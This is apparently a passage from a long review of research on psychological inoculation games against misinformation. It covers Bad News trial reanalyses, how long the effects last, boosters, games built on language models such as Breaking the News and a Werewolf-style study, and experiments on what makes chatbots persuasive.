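Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reply that disbelieving something true can do more harm than believing something false. They think it is worse to reject the evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work, and perhaps go unvaccinated, than to believe that phone masts cause the disease. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of news judgements, found that people can already tell true news from false and that, when they err, they lean towards disbelief. Raising belief in true news could therefore improve judgement more than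 further lowering belief in false news, but a game that works mainly through suspicion makes people lean further towards disbelief.

Both arguments depend on how much trust in sound posts falls. It fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the designers' surveys, which would be easy to accept in return for better discernment. In the Canadian experiments it fell by half a standard deviation, and discernment did not improve.

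### The results from India

The clearest improvement in discernment after *Bad News* came from *Inoculation against conspiracy theories* (Iyengar, Gupta and Priya, 2023), in which 1,002 adults from Indian universities rated Indian headlines before and after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data and found that discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in the Western studies. But all the participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards. If true and false headlines were easier to tell apart in the second set, participants would have seemed to improve even if the game taught them nothing.

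Seabrooke and colleagues tested this with 150 people of Indian nationality recruited online. They used the same headlines but swapped the two sets for half the participants. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not clearly change either.

This result casts doubt on the earlier one but doesn't explain it. If easier headlines had produced the original improvement, the 74 participants who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, but they only became somewhat more suspicious. The headlines were older by the second study, and its participants came from a paid survey panel, so they may have differed from the first group in ways that affected the results.

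The second study was also too small to settle whether the game has a slight benefit. Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them a 95 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed one of 0.10. Each person judged only two true and six false headlines in each round, as in the original, so a single odd headline could have shifted the result. Neither Indian study had a comparison group.

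### The larger meta-analysis

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) also used signal detection theory but reached the opposite conclusion. It combined 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,025 participants in total, in a single statistical model. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious overall. Van der Linden co-wrote the paper.

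In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford says that this work meets very high standards and that it moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. His remaining doubt is that all the data come from the inoculation researchers' own group. If their test posts share a flaw, such as signs of manipulation that are more obvious than in real life, pooling 33 experiments would not remove it, and participants would be getting better at a task that was too easy.

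The two sides' results on discernment are closer than their conclusions suggest. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of 14 experiments with *Bad News*, and most of the estimated changes in discernment are slightly above zero. Few are statistically significant, but many of the experiments were small and could have missed a real improvement that a model pooling many experiments can detect. A true gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation would fit most of the evidence on both sides.

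Seabrooke and colleagues may also dismiss one favourable result too quickly. In a Swedish classroom study by Axelsson and colleagues, who include both of the game's designers, the area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 among 516 students. Seabrooke and colleagues call this effect negligible, at 0.06 standard deviations. That figure seems too small, because a rise of 0.04 in the area would normally correspond to an effect several times larger. An effect of 0.06 would also not normally be statistically significant in a group this size, but this one was. However, the Swedish study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the game.

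The findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Suspicion rose in most of the *Bad News* experiments the Southampton researchers examined, yet Simchon and colleagues find no increase across the 33 experiments they analysed. Perhaps the increase is specific to *Bad News* and similar games, and disappears in a larger pool that includes videos. The choice of test posts may also matter. In the randomised *Bad Vaxx* trials by Appel and colleagues, players became more discerning without reliably losing trust in the matched neutral posts. These trials are probably the best single piece of evidence on the designers' side, but they concern one topic, and the designers wrote the test.

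*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis from outside both camps, covers 42 studies with control groups and 42,530 participants in total. Only 12 of the studies reported discernment, which improved by 0.20 standard deviations on average, and trust in real information also rose. These averages include graphics and courses as well as games. But Seabrooke and colleagues note that inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news in the studies that this meta-analysis shares with the 2023 reanalysis.

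The critics' case is strong for *Bad News*, fairly strong for *Go Viral!* and untested for many later games. It rests on experiments with very few true posts. The designers' case covers far more people and more kinds of inoculation, but depends on material from one network of researchers. Some of their trials cannot help answer the question. For example, *How to "inoculate" against multimodal misinformation*, which reports a trial of *Cat Park*, left the game's effect on ratings of real information to future research. On both sides, the evidence comes from people who judged posts at leisure and knew they were in a study.

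### Adding feedback

*Bad News* plausibly teaches suspicion more easily than discernment, because players spend 15 minutes with manipulative posts and get almost no practice in recognising sound ones. The techniques are also an imperfect guide to what is false. Reputable newspapers sometimes use polarising language, so a player who has learned to distrust it will trust some accurate reports less.

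One remedy is to have players practise judging both real and misleading posts and tell them whether they were right. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. The team included Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who had helped design the games. The feedback exercises improved discernment, mainly because players got better at recognising real news.

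Their fourth experiment, with 2,558 participants, compared people who only played *Bad News* with people who played it and then did the exercises. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' compilation, discernment among those who only played fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance, and suspicion rose by 0.35. Among those who also did the exercises, discernment rose by 0.06 and suspicion by 0.16. The exercises therefore limited suspicion more than they improved discernment. In two later experiments, which had no comparison group, discernment rose by 0.06 and 0.19, and in the second people became slightly more trusting.

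Feedback does not always help. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023), some of the 282 participants practised sorting true and false news with feedback, either as a game or as a plain exercise, while others played *Bad News* or did nothing. The groups did not differ in how well they then told true news from false. Seabrooke and colleagues still favour training with examples and feedback, because people seem to judge headlines largely by intuition, and examples may train intuition better than a list of techniques does. In separate work, they found that the same kind of training markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones.

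Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest combining the game with other tools, including accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether a headline is true. The two could complement each other because the game draws attention to how a post tries to influence its readers, while a prompt draws attention to whether its claim is correct. Readers need both because a post's emotional tone doesn't show whether it is accurate.

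## How long the effect lasts

Most trials of these games end within minutes of play. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier reviews found mainly small, short-term evaluations. It also repeats the claim that *Bad News* can make players more resistant to misinformation for up to three months, but that figure comes from an experiment whose participants kept practising during those months. When the same experimenters' participants went two months without practice, most of the effect disappeared.

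### Three months with tests, two months without

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which people played *Bad News* or *Tetris* and rated the reliability of posts. In the first, participants rated 18 misleading posts before playing, straight afterwards and three more times over the next three months. In the second, they rated posts before playing, straight afterwards and two months later.

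The table gives average ratings of misleading posts on a seven-point scale, only for people who completed every test. The data come from *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020).

| Group | Before | Straight after | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, *Bad News* (58 people) | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
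| First experiment, *Tetris* (60 people) | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Second experiment, *Bad News* (54 people) | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| Second experiment, *Tetris* (56 people) | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 |

In the first experiment, ratings fell by 0.53 points more among *Bad News* players than among *Tetris* players, both right after the game and three months later. In the second, the difference was 0.43 at first and 0.15 after two months, when it was no longer statistically significant.

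One explanation is that each round of ratings made players use what they had learned. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a testing schedule, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Both groups also took a test right after playing, so the comparison is between people who took more tests between that one and the final one and people who took none. Nobody in either experiment took only a late test.

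The third experiment tested whether players were just remembering their earlier answers. They rated a new set of misleading posts 2.79 on average, almost the same as the 2.83 they gave the first set straight after the game. Memorised answers therefore do not explain the lasting effect.

Trust in real posts also dropped after the game, by about 0.4 of a point in each of the first two experiments. In the second experiment, it had risen from 4.23 to 4.60 two months later, close to its level before the game. The extra suspicion seems to have worn off along with the benefit. However, the researchers warn that they used too few real posts to measure this reliably.

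### How a test prolongs the effect

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) examined whether testing people right after an intervention makes its effect last longer. Some participants watched an inoculation video and rated posts both immediately and 48 hours later. Others watched the video but rated posts only at 48 hours. At that point, those who had also rated posts immediately were 0.42 standard deviations better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. Those who had rated posts only at 48 hours were 0.01 better. Results were similar in a second study, with 673 participants, that used a game.

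Older follow-up studies tested players straight after a game and again a month later. The first test served as practice, so the second measured the effect of the game and the practice together. Ordinary players don't take a test after the game, so these studies are less reliable as evidence of how long the effect lasts for them.

Ending the game with a test may help the effect last. In two laboratory experiments, Leder and colleagues compared people who took an ordinary test after *Bad News* with people who also learned whether their answers were right. A week later, the group that received feedback judged both misleading and real posts more accurately. Feedback therefore seems to help beyond the practice that a test already provides.

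### Boosters for text, games and videos

A booster is a short repeat of the treatment, given before the effect wears off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how fast the effects of three kinds of inoculation fade and whether a booster after about ten days helps. In the text and game experiments, each treated participant took only one test after the treatment, so earlier tests could not have inflated the result.

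The text experiment was the closest to McGuire's, because participants had to withstand an attack. They read about the scientific consensus on climate change and about misleading attempts to deny it. On the same day, or about one or four weeks later, they read a misleading petition that suggested scientists disagree. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%).

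Without the inoculation, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84 to 80 percent. When people read the inoculation message before the petition on the same day, their average estimate rose from 85 to 92 percent. The advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations that day, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, by which time the researchers had expected it to be gone. With a second reading, the 29-day figure was 0.48, but the difference from a single reading was not statistically significant. The message combined the warning with information about the consensus itself, so the effect may have lasted partly because people remembered that one fact.

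The game experiment used *Bad News* and ended with 674 participants. Its booster was a new five-minute chapter in which players chose three techniques to revise and used them in a fresh scenario. The table compares the preregistered predictions with the results.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Players trust misleading posts less on the day | Yes, by 0.78 standard deviations |
| The effect is still there after 10 days | Not shown: 0.24 standard deviations after 9 days (p = 0.061) |
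| Without a booster, the effect is gone after 30 days | No significant effect after 29 days, but a small one remains possible |
| With a booster, the effect is still there after 30 days | Not shown |
| The booster improves memory of the game | Yes |
| The booster increases motivation to resist misinformation | No |

A single test at 29 days compared the control group, people who had played once, and people who had also played the booster, and showed no significant difference among the three (p = 0.073). The plan was for 220 people per group, but the groups averaged 135, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected to an earlier draft calling such results "mixed evidence", and the researchers agreed to call them no evidence or inconclusive.

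The game experiment also measured trust only in misleading posts, so even the effect on the first day could partly be suspicion of posts in general. The experiment therefore cannot show how long any improvement in telling misleading posts from accurate ones lasts.

The main experiment on videos tested a 30-second clip about emotionally manipulative language. On the day people watched it, the clip improved their ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.30 standard deviations. Among the 2,220 people who completed the study, the advantage over the control group after 29 days was 0.23 with no booster and 0.25 for people who had watched the same video again. It was 0.26 for people whose booster video warned of the threat but explained nothing, and 0.44 for people whose booster video repeated the explanation without the warning.

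According to the paper's summary, text and video can work for a month, while games seem to fade faster. The comparison is unfair to games because everyone in this video experiment also took a test on the first day, and the *Bad News* players did not. Capewell's results suggest that such a test is itself a booster. In the earlier video experiments, where separate groups took the test at different times, the effect lost statistical significance within two weeks, much as it did for the game.

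One reviewer thought the effects were too short-lived to justify the vaccine metaphor or the words "long-term" in the title. The researchers replied that in memory research, anything beyond a few seconds counts as long-term. They kept both but added a caution that psychological inoculation is weaker than a real vaccine and wears off sooner.

### A forgetting curve

People usually forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The simplest curve with that shape is

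E(t) = E0 · e^(−kt)

E0 is the effect on the day of the game, E(t) is the effect t days later, and k sets how fast the effect fades. Each day, the same share of the remaining effect disappears.

The *Bad News* results, 0.779 standard deviations on the day and 0.244 nine days later, give

k = ln(0.779 / 0.244) / 9 ≈ 0.129

At that rate the effect shrinks by about 12 percent a day and halves every 5.4 days. It would be 0.41 after five days, 0.13 after two weeks and 0.02 after 29 days.

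The curve is only an illustration, because a curve of this kind can be fitted perfectly to any two points, and the second point is very uncertain. The data are compatible with no effect on day nine, or with one as large as 0.50, which would give a half-life of two weeks.

The text experiment, which measured the effect three times, suggests that the simple formula underestimates the effect in later weeks. A curve through the results from the day of the intervention and day eight predicts an effect of 0.07 after 29 days, but the researchers measured 0.28. Perhaps some people forget the lesson within days while others remember it for much longer.

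Testing different people on different days is a better way to trace how the effect changes over time. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) did this in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, using the version of *Bad Vaxx* in which players fight misinformation. They tested each participant once, on a random day between 0 and 30. Players' advantage in discernment was 0.76 standard deviations over the first ten days, 0.28 over the next ten and 0.31 over the last ten. Only the first was statistically significant.

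The evidence for this apparent steep drop and plateau is weak. The study recruited 8,525 people, but the degrees of freedom in its statistical tests imply that the first comparison used fewer than 50 and the last about 125, spread over five groups. The plausible range for the first effect was 0.04 to 1.47. Players had also already rehearsed the lesson twice, first in a feedback exercise at the end of the game and then by writing a message to help protect other people.

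People who replayed the game after ten days still had a significant advantage in the last period. This is the best evidence that a booster can prolong a game's effect, though they did not differ significantly from people who had played once. Reading a player's message was a poor substitute for playing, giving people an advantage of only 0.13 standard deviations over the following ten days, which could easily be due to chance.

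### Memory or motivation

According to the traditional theory, inoculation fades because people stop feeling threatened and lose the will to defend themselves. According to the memory account, it fades because they forget what they learned, such as which techniques the game covered and how each one works. Forgetting could also explain why the text's effect might last longer than the game's. The climate message prepared people for one particular claim, whereas a *Bad News* player has to remember a general technique and recognise it in an unfamiliar post.

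The 2025 experiments measured both memory and motivation. Participants answered factual questions about the treatment, such as whether it had covered false petitions. They also rated three statements about their motivation from 1 to 7, including that thinking about misinformation "makes me want to defend my attitudes against deceptive news".

Memory mattered more than motivation. Compared with a single treatment, boosters improved memory by 0.74 standard deviations in the text experiment and 0.54 in the game experiment, without detectably changing motivation in either. In the game experiment, people who remembered more also trusted misleading posts less. Motivation had no significant direct link with that trust, though more motivated players remembered more. In the text experiment, both memory and motivation mattered.

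These links do not prove that remembering the lesson causes better judgement, because careful people may be good at both. The video boosters are a stronger test, since the researchers randomly assigned people to them. The memory video worked better than the threat video, as the memory account predicts. In his signed review, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubts that the threat video could have worked, because it gave viewers nothing to learn.

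Two results do not fit the memory account well. Watching the original video again improved memory slightly more than the memory video did (0.33 standard deviations against 0.27), yet it barely prolonged the effect on judgement. The *Bad News* booster clearly improved memory but had no detectable effect on ratings a month later. Remembering a lesson may be necessary but not enough, because a person still has to think of it while reading a post.

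### Videos after two and four and a half weeks

PERIL, an American research lab that studies extremism, ran a more recent study between January and July 2026, reported in *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*. In the part with follow-ups, 2,394 adults either watched a short video or watched nothing. The video was about a technique used in Holocaust denial, raising misleading questions about settled facts. Both groups then had to recognise the technique in a post unrelated to antisemitism.

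| Time of test | Watched a video | Did not watch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| About two weeks | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| About four and a half weeks | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The viewers never got worse, although PERIL describes the effect as fading from an early peak and then leveling off. Their lead shrank because people who had seen no video improved by 20 points. The same people took all three tests, so the non-viewers may have learned from the tests, or the weaker ones may have dropped out. If the non-viewers did learn from the tests, the tests probably also helped the viewers keep their skill, and the study cannot show how well the viewers would have done without them.

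Converting the percentages with the *z* function used for d′ allows a rough comparison with the games. The gaps become 0.76, 0.38 and 0.34 standard deviations, close to the estimates for *Bad Vaxx*. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but there is no sign here that the effect of 15 minutes of play lasts longer than that of a 20- to 45-second video. Length did matter among the videos, as the effect of the shortest AI-presented one held up less well than those of the others.

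After four and a half weeks, 57 percent of viewers could not recall the video, but they still recognised the technique more often than people who had not watched it. PERIL concludes that the skill lasts longer than the memory of the video. This does not necessarily contradict the memory account, because people can forget watching a video and still know what it taught.

### Who comes back for the last test

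Experiments also lose participants before the follow-up tests. In the *Bad News* experiment with no tests in between, 194 people started and 110 finished. People with a high interest in the news made up 57 percent of those who started and 68 percent of those who finished. The 2025 game experiment lost 47 percent of the participants due for a test after a month, and the main video experiment lost 60 percent. PERIL's summary gives no dropout figures.

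A game can appear to grow more effective over time if the players it helped are more likely to return for the follow-up. Suppose a game improves half its players by 0.8 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest, so that the average effect is 0.4. If everyone in the first half returns a month later but only half of the others do, the average among those who return is 0.53, even though no player has changed. Leder and colleagues point out that in the 2021 experiments, ratings after the game varied twice as much among *Bad News* players as in the control group, which suggests that this game also affected some players far more than others.

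A control group helps account for dropout if it loses the same kinds of people as the group that played the game. In the 2025 experiments, dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Even when the groups remain comparable, the results come only from people who returned for another survey, and they may pay more attention than the average player.

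None of these follow-ups tested a game built on a language model, and none measured whether people could resist a chatbot. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again five to ten months later, but only to see how long the persuasion had lasted, and those participants had not been inoculated. Because the field is so new, a delayed test of resistance may exist that is not covered here. To measure the effect of a game by itself, researchers would have to wait several weeks after play and then give each player a single conversation with a persuasive chatbot, because an earlier conversation could act as a booster.

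## Games in which a language model is audience, assistant or opponent

In *Bad News*, players choose from prewritten posts, which draw prewritten replies. In a game built on a language model, players can write whatever they like, and a simulated audience can respond to it. Each session is different, which gives people a reason to play again, and a second session could act as a booster.

When the player and the model make up the content as they go, designers cannot check beforehand that each attack is weak and well refuted, as they can in a scripted game. Trials are also harder to interpret, because each player receives a slightly different treatment.

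Such games are still rare. Abed and colleagues searched the literature in September 2025 and reviewed 54 games about misinformation. Players created the misleading content themselves in eight of them, and only one game let players create content with generative AI.

### A scripted game about AI tools

Designers wrote games of this kind about AI before they built AI into them. *Efficacy of Educational Misinformation Games* (Shi, 2023) describes a browser game about a city council election, written a few months after ChatGPT came out. The player works for a candidate called Perry, sorts facts about two voters into profiles, and picks the headlines most likely to sway each voter.

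Then a deepfake, a fabricated but realistic video, shows Perry insulting those same voters. A press conference barely helps. The social media company wants an enormous fee to remove the video, and lawmakers have no law to apply. The successful tactic is to pay programmers to run AI bots that post invented anecdotes about the opponent. Perry wins, but the maximum level of voter support falls because many voters no longer know what to believe.

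The player chooses from prepared options throughout, so the game shows what AI tools can do but gives no practice in dealing with one. About a dozen people checked whether it was easy to use, but Shi did not have the time or resources to test whether it taught them anything. Any such test should also measure trust in reliable content, because every honest remedy in the story fails and the smear campaign succeeds.

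### A round of *Breaking the News*

*Breaking the News* is a two-player game with a language model as the audience. It is set in Southland, a fictional country struggling with a new virus. One player, the Influencer, works for a company that sells Product R, a traditional remedy that nobody has rigorously tested. The other, the Journalist, defends a new drug called Max. Clinical trials of Max gave inconsistent results, so the Journalist cannot simply announce that it works. Both players know all this from the start.

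In the first round, a newspaper known for its anti-corruption stance reports that a renowned medical expert recommends Product R. The Influencer writes a post that exploits the story. OpenAI's GPT-4o then responds as five citizens, each with a comment and a trust score from 0 (complete trust in the Journalist) to 10 (complete trust in the Influencer). The Journalist reads the post and the reactions and publishes a rebuttal, and GPT-4o gives a new trust score for each citizen.

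The citizens in the table come from the game, but the scores are invented to show how a round works.

| Citizen | After the Influencer's post | After the Journalist's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emily, 16, a student who believes what friends share | 8 | 6 |
| Alex, 36, a manager who skims headlines | 6 | 4 |
| Maria, 46, a housewife devoted to natural remedies | 9 | 8 |
| John, 78, a retired nurse wary of online news | 3 | 2 |
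| Sophia, 27, a designer who is always on social media | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6.8 | 5.2 |

This Journalist has moved every citizen but would still lose if the game ended here, because the Influencer wins with a final average above 5. The game has four rounds, and opinions carry over from one to the next. Players also earn money according to their scores and can spend it on hints.

In the second round, a widow blames Max for her husband's death. In the third, the Influencer gets the bad news that the expert's institute took money from a billionaire whose ex-wife owns a company that makes such remedies. In the fourth, a viral video claims that drug companies had a doctor murdered to protect their profits. When the news was against them, Influencers tended to avoid or distort the facts and build a positive image instead.

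This design is closer in one respect to McGuire's experiments than *Bad News* is. A rebuttal follows every misleading post, and the Journalist has to write a defence, as some of the students in the early experiments did. But the quality of the rebuttal depends on the opponent, and some players found their match lopsided.

### The prompt behind the citizens

A single model plays all five citizens, following one long prompt. The prompt gives the story of Southland and the outbreak, and instructs the model to react as each citizen in turn. It describes the citizens' ages, jobs, politics, personalities and media habits, then sets the format of the answers and explains the trust scores.

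In the instructions, Maria is "Not susceptible to misinformation" yet believes almost blindly in natural remedies. The prompt also includes a request for a wider spread of scores, so some of the disagreement among the citizens may come from that request rather than from their characters.

Two other features of the prompt are more serious. It labels the first message of each round as misinformation and the second as a correction, which real readers would have to work out for themselves. Its scoring guide describes only how far a citizen believes fake news, and gives low scores to people who are cautious and check things. A citizen who believed nobody would presumably score low too, so the Journalist would win. The game could reward the same general suspicion that critics found among *Bad News* players.

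### What the players learned

The researchers tested the game on 47 adults of East Asian origin, with an average age of 26. They formed 24 pairs, with a researcher filling the empty place. Players answered questionnaires seven to ten days before the session and again straight after.

One of these was a test in which people label 20 headlines as real or fake. The average score rose from 11.5 to 12.5, a gain of about 0.43 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Guessing would give an average of 10, so the players were still not very good at the task. Calling every headline fake would also score 10, because half of them were real. The total score doesn't show whether players improved on the fake headlines, the real ones or both.

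Players also rated themselves higher on understanding and critically evaluating media, and said they were more likely to verify what they read. Their confidence in dealing with fake news hardly rose, from 15.2 to 15.3 out of 21.

Players' ratings of their own ability to produce influential media rose from 36.0 to 37.9, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that high initial ratings left little room for improvement, and that four rounds may have been too few. These self-ratings do not show whether anyone became more persuasive. Players typically wrote longer and fuller messages in the last two rounds, and one said they had grown more confident in producing misinformation.

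For comparison, the researchers separately recruited 50 people who spent about an hour reading 40 misleading posts on similar topics, having been told in advance that the posts were misinformation. These readers became more confident and more willing to verify information but did not improve significantly on the headline test. The researchers conclude that exposure alone isn't enough and see the players' unchanged confidence as a sign of healthy caution.

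That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign people to play or read, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also tested each group's change separately instead of comparing the two changes. If the readers' scores rose too, a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that chance would produce a difference this large between the changes more than a quarter of the time. Even a clear difference would not show what the language model contributed, because players also had an opponent, instructions, hints and rebuttals.

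*Breaking the News* cannot show which role taught more, either, because it reports test scores only for all players together. Its description of the game has roles assigned at random, but its description of the procedure has each pair deciding between themselves. If pairs did choose, even separate scores for each role would not allow a reliable comparison, since confident writers might have preferred to be the Influencer.

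The interviews show no obvious difference between Influencers and Journalists. Eighteen Influencers and 17 Journalists mentioned noticing emotional manipulation as a tactic. Overall, 31 of the 47 players showed more awareness of the motives behind messages. One Influencer was struck that "the cost of creating rumors is so low". But most players did not expect to challenge misinformation on social media after the game, and five felt less confident about debunking it because they had seen how firmly some citizens held their beliefs.

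### What moves a model and what moves people

Players studied the citizens closely enough to work out that three responded to emotion and two wanted evidence. One player described using the citizens' reactions "to control the score". This is useful practice if real people react the same way, but the researchers did not ask any real readers to score the posts.

The simulated citizens may react differently from real people for several reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to avoid misinformation and to answer in line with scientific consensus, so the citizens may favour calm, scientific-sounding posts even when their evidence is weak. Players sometimes wrote strongly emotional posts and were frustrated when the citizens did not react as expected. The model can also invent a reason for trusting a post, and the player may wrongly conclude that the argument was good. Its training text also comes largely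 from Western sources, whereas all the players were East Asian.

GPT-4o also wrote one of the two hints on sale in each round, and the designers used its feedback when they adjusted the difficulty of the news items. A player who followed GPT-4o's hint may have pleased the citizens partly because the same model was evaluating its own advice.

A simulated audience can match people's average scores and still mislead players about which messages work on people. Suppose real readers would give a frightening story a trust score of 7 and a scientific-sounding post a 5, while the model would score the story 5 and the post 7. Both average 6, but a player who learns from the model will drop the story, which works better on people. To validate such an audience, researchers would have to check whether the model ranks pairs of drafts in the same order as people do, as well as whether the overall scores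 agree.

How much this matters depends on the game's purpose. If players only need to learn to name a technique, an audience that reacts unusually may do little harm, because players still practise the technique and see an opponent counter it. The problem is bigger if the game is meant to show players what they might fall for. A player whose frightening story fails to sway the citizens may decide that such stories are harmless.

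The bias towards scientific-sounding posts might accidentally help protect players against AI persuasion. The chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments persuaded people by providing information, and an audience that rewards this style would give players practice with it. But this is speculation, and a game designed to teach this would need a model that responds to such arguments as people do.

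### A manipulator with a chatbot

Manipulators who have a chatbot as an assistant get a different kind of practice, because they still have to fool people. Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sword and Shield*, using a version of the party game *Werewolf*, in which a group tries to identify a hidden enemy. They divided 25 people in Singapore into five groups, each with one secret Disinformer, one publicly known Moderator and three ordinary Users. The groups discussed contentious topics on a simulated forum.

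The Disinformer had to argue for an assigned view, such as that women should do national service, and post at least one falsehood in every round. All five players had a private chatbot, web search and a guide to disinformation techniques, which was adapted partly from work by the designers of *Bad News*. At the end of each of the four rounds, the group debated who the Disinformer was and voted. Each player on the winning side received about two US dollars.

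The published counts work out to about 20 chatbot uses per Disinformer, 10 per User and 8 per Moderator. The rules required everyone to use it at least eight times, so only the Disinformers went far beyond the minimum. They most often asked for advice on how to play the role (27 percent of their use), followed by background information (20 percent) and true facts (18 percent). They could use true facts to support their case or change them slightly to make a falsehood. Moderators and Users mostly asked for background information.

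The table shows what each Disinformer did and how often the group caught them.

| Group | What the Disinformer did | Rounds in which the group caught them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posted AI-generated text throughout | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | Posted AI text with little editing, some of it off topic | 3 of 4, and a tie |
| 3 | Used the chatbot to check false claims, and added invented personal stories | 1 of 4 |
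| 4 | Used the chatbot for research but wrote the falsehoods personally | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | Asked for strategy and posted edited half-truths | 0 of 4 |

The three Disinformers who edited the chatbot's text or wrote their own falsehoods were harder to catch than the two who relied on its unedited replies, which were long and formal and did not always fit the discussion. The fourth Disinformer asked for fake news but found the results too exaggerated to use. The fifth tried to falsify a statistic on life expectancy, which the chatbot had given as about 8 years, but accidentally changed it to an accurate number. This player still found the chatbot helpful, and said that having it as a "neutral party" eased some of the guilt of deceiving people.

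There were only five Disinformers, so the pattern could easily have other causes. The third Disinformer was friendly and chatty, which made the false stories easier to believe. In the fourth group, an ordinary User kept claiming to be the Disinformer and drew attention away from the real one.

The groups caught the Disinformer outright in only 5 of 20 rounds, the rate expected from picking at random among the four players with hidden roles. The comparison is rough, partly because one group began voting for a different person each round to guarantee a reward. Still, the guide to techniques evidently did not make the Disinformers easy to find. Players often suspected people who held unpopular opinions or wrote emotionally. In the first group, a User who opposed compulsory service for women received the most votes in three rounds in a row.

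The chatbot was less useful to the defenders. Three Users gave it details of the discussion and asked who the Disinformer was, but its suggestions rarely matched their votes, and one User ignored its correct answers. It worked better on narrow questions. One User asked whether the Disinformer's claims were accurate, got the answer "No", and used it to undermine the Disinformer's credibility.

The falsehoods also changed few minds. Opinions moved towards the Disinformer's view in only three of eight instances, by 0.25 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. But the chatbot was an uncensored open model, which Lim and colleagues describe as weaker at reasoning than the best commercial models of the time, and both sides would have far more capable models to help them today.

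Lim and colleagues studied how people behave and did not test inoculation. They had no comparison group and did not measure whether players could resist manipulation better afterwards. However, their results suggest that games with a hidden manipulator may teach people to distrust whoever disagrees with the group rather than to examine what is said.

### Games with a model to convince or outwit

Other designs give the model a more active part. *Shots and Boosters* (2025) proposes a game in which players decide whether a post is genuine and then try to persuade an AI agent that they are right. The agent judges their reasoning by journalistic standards, gives detailed feedback and adjusts the difficulty. Later, it sends short reminders of what they learned, which could work as boosters. Players would practise honest argument instead of manipulation, but they could learn how to persuade the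 agent rather than how to judge a post.

In Secret Agent, a group game described in *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026), players choose words for an AI image generator. One player, the secret agent, picks words meant to bring out the AI's biases, and the others try to identify the agent. When the theme was "tech employee", one girl accused another of being the agent because she had chosen the obvious word "computer". The researchers saw players think hard about which words would trigger bias, but some of the discussion was only about the other players' behavior, as in the *Werewolf* study.

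*Cracking Aegis* (2025) presents an adversarial game with a language model, but its subject is privacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), players act out a model's training. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) is based on a contest in which students run AI bots.

In *Breaking the News*, the *Werewolf* study and Secret Agent, nobody instructed the model to change the player's own mind, so none of them gives players practice in resisting an AI that has been told to persuade them. That kind of practice would come closest to McGuire's method.

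## Whether the protection extends to persuasion by chatbots

Players who finish *Bad News* have practised six techniques, most of which make a post look more frightening, divisive or official than it should. A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind may not need any of them. The game might still help, perhaps by making players warier or quicker to argue back, but few researchers have tested this. The evidence so far comes from research on what makes chatbots persuasive and from two small experiments with exercises that resemble parts of a game.

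### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. As in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its strategy and whether the model had information about the participant.

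On average, a conversation shifted ratings by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
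| Instructions to supply facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the participant | 0.4 |

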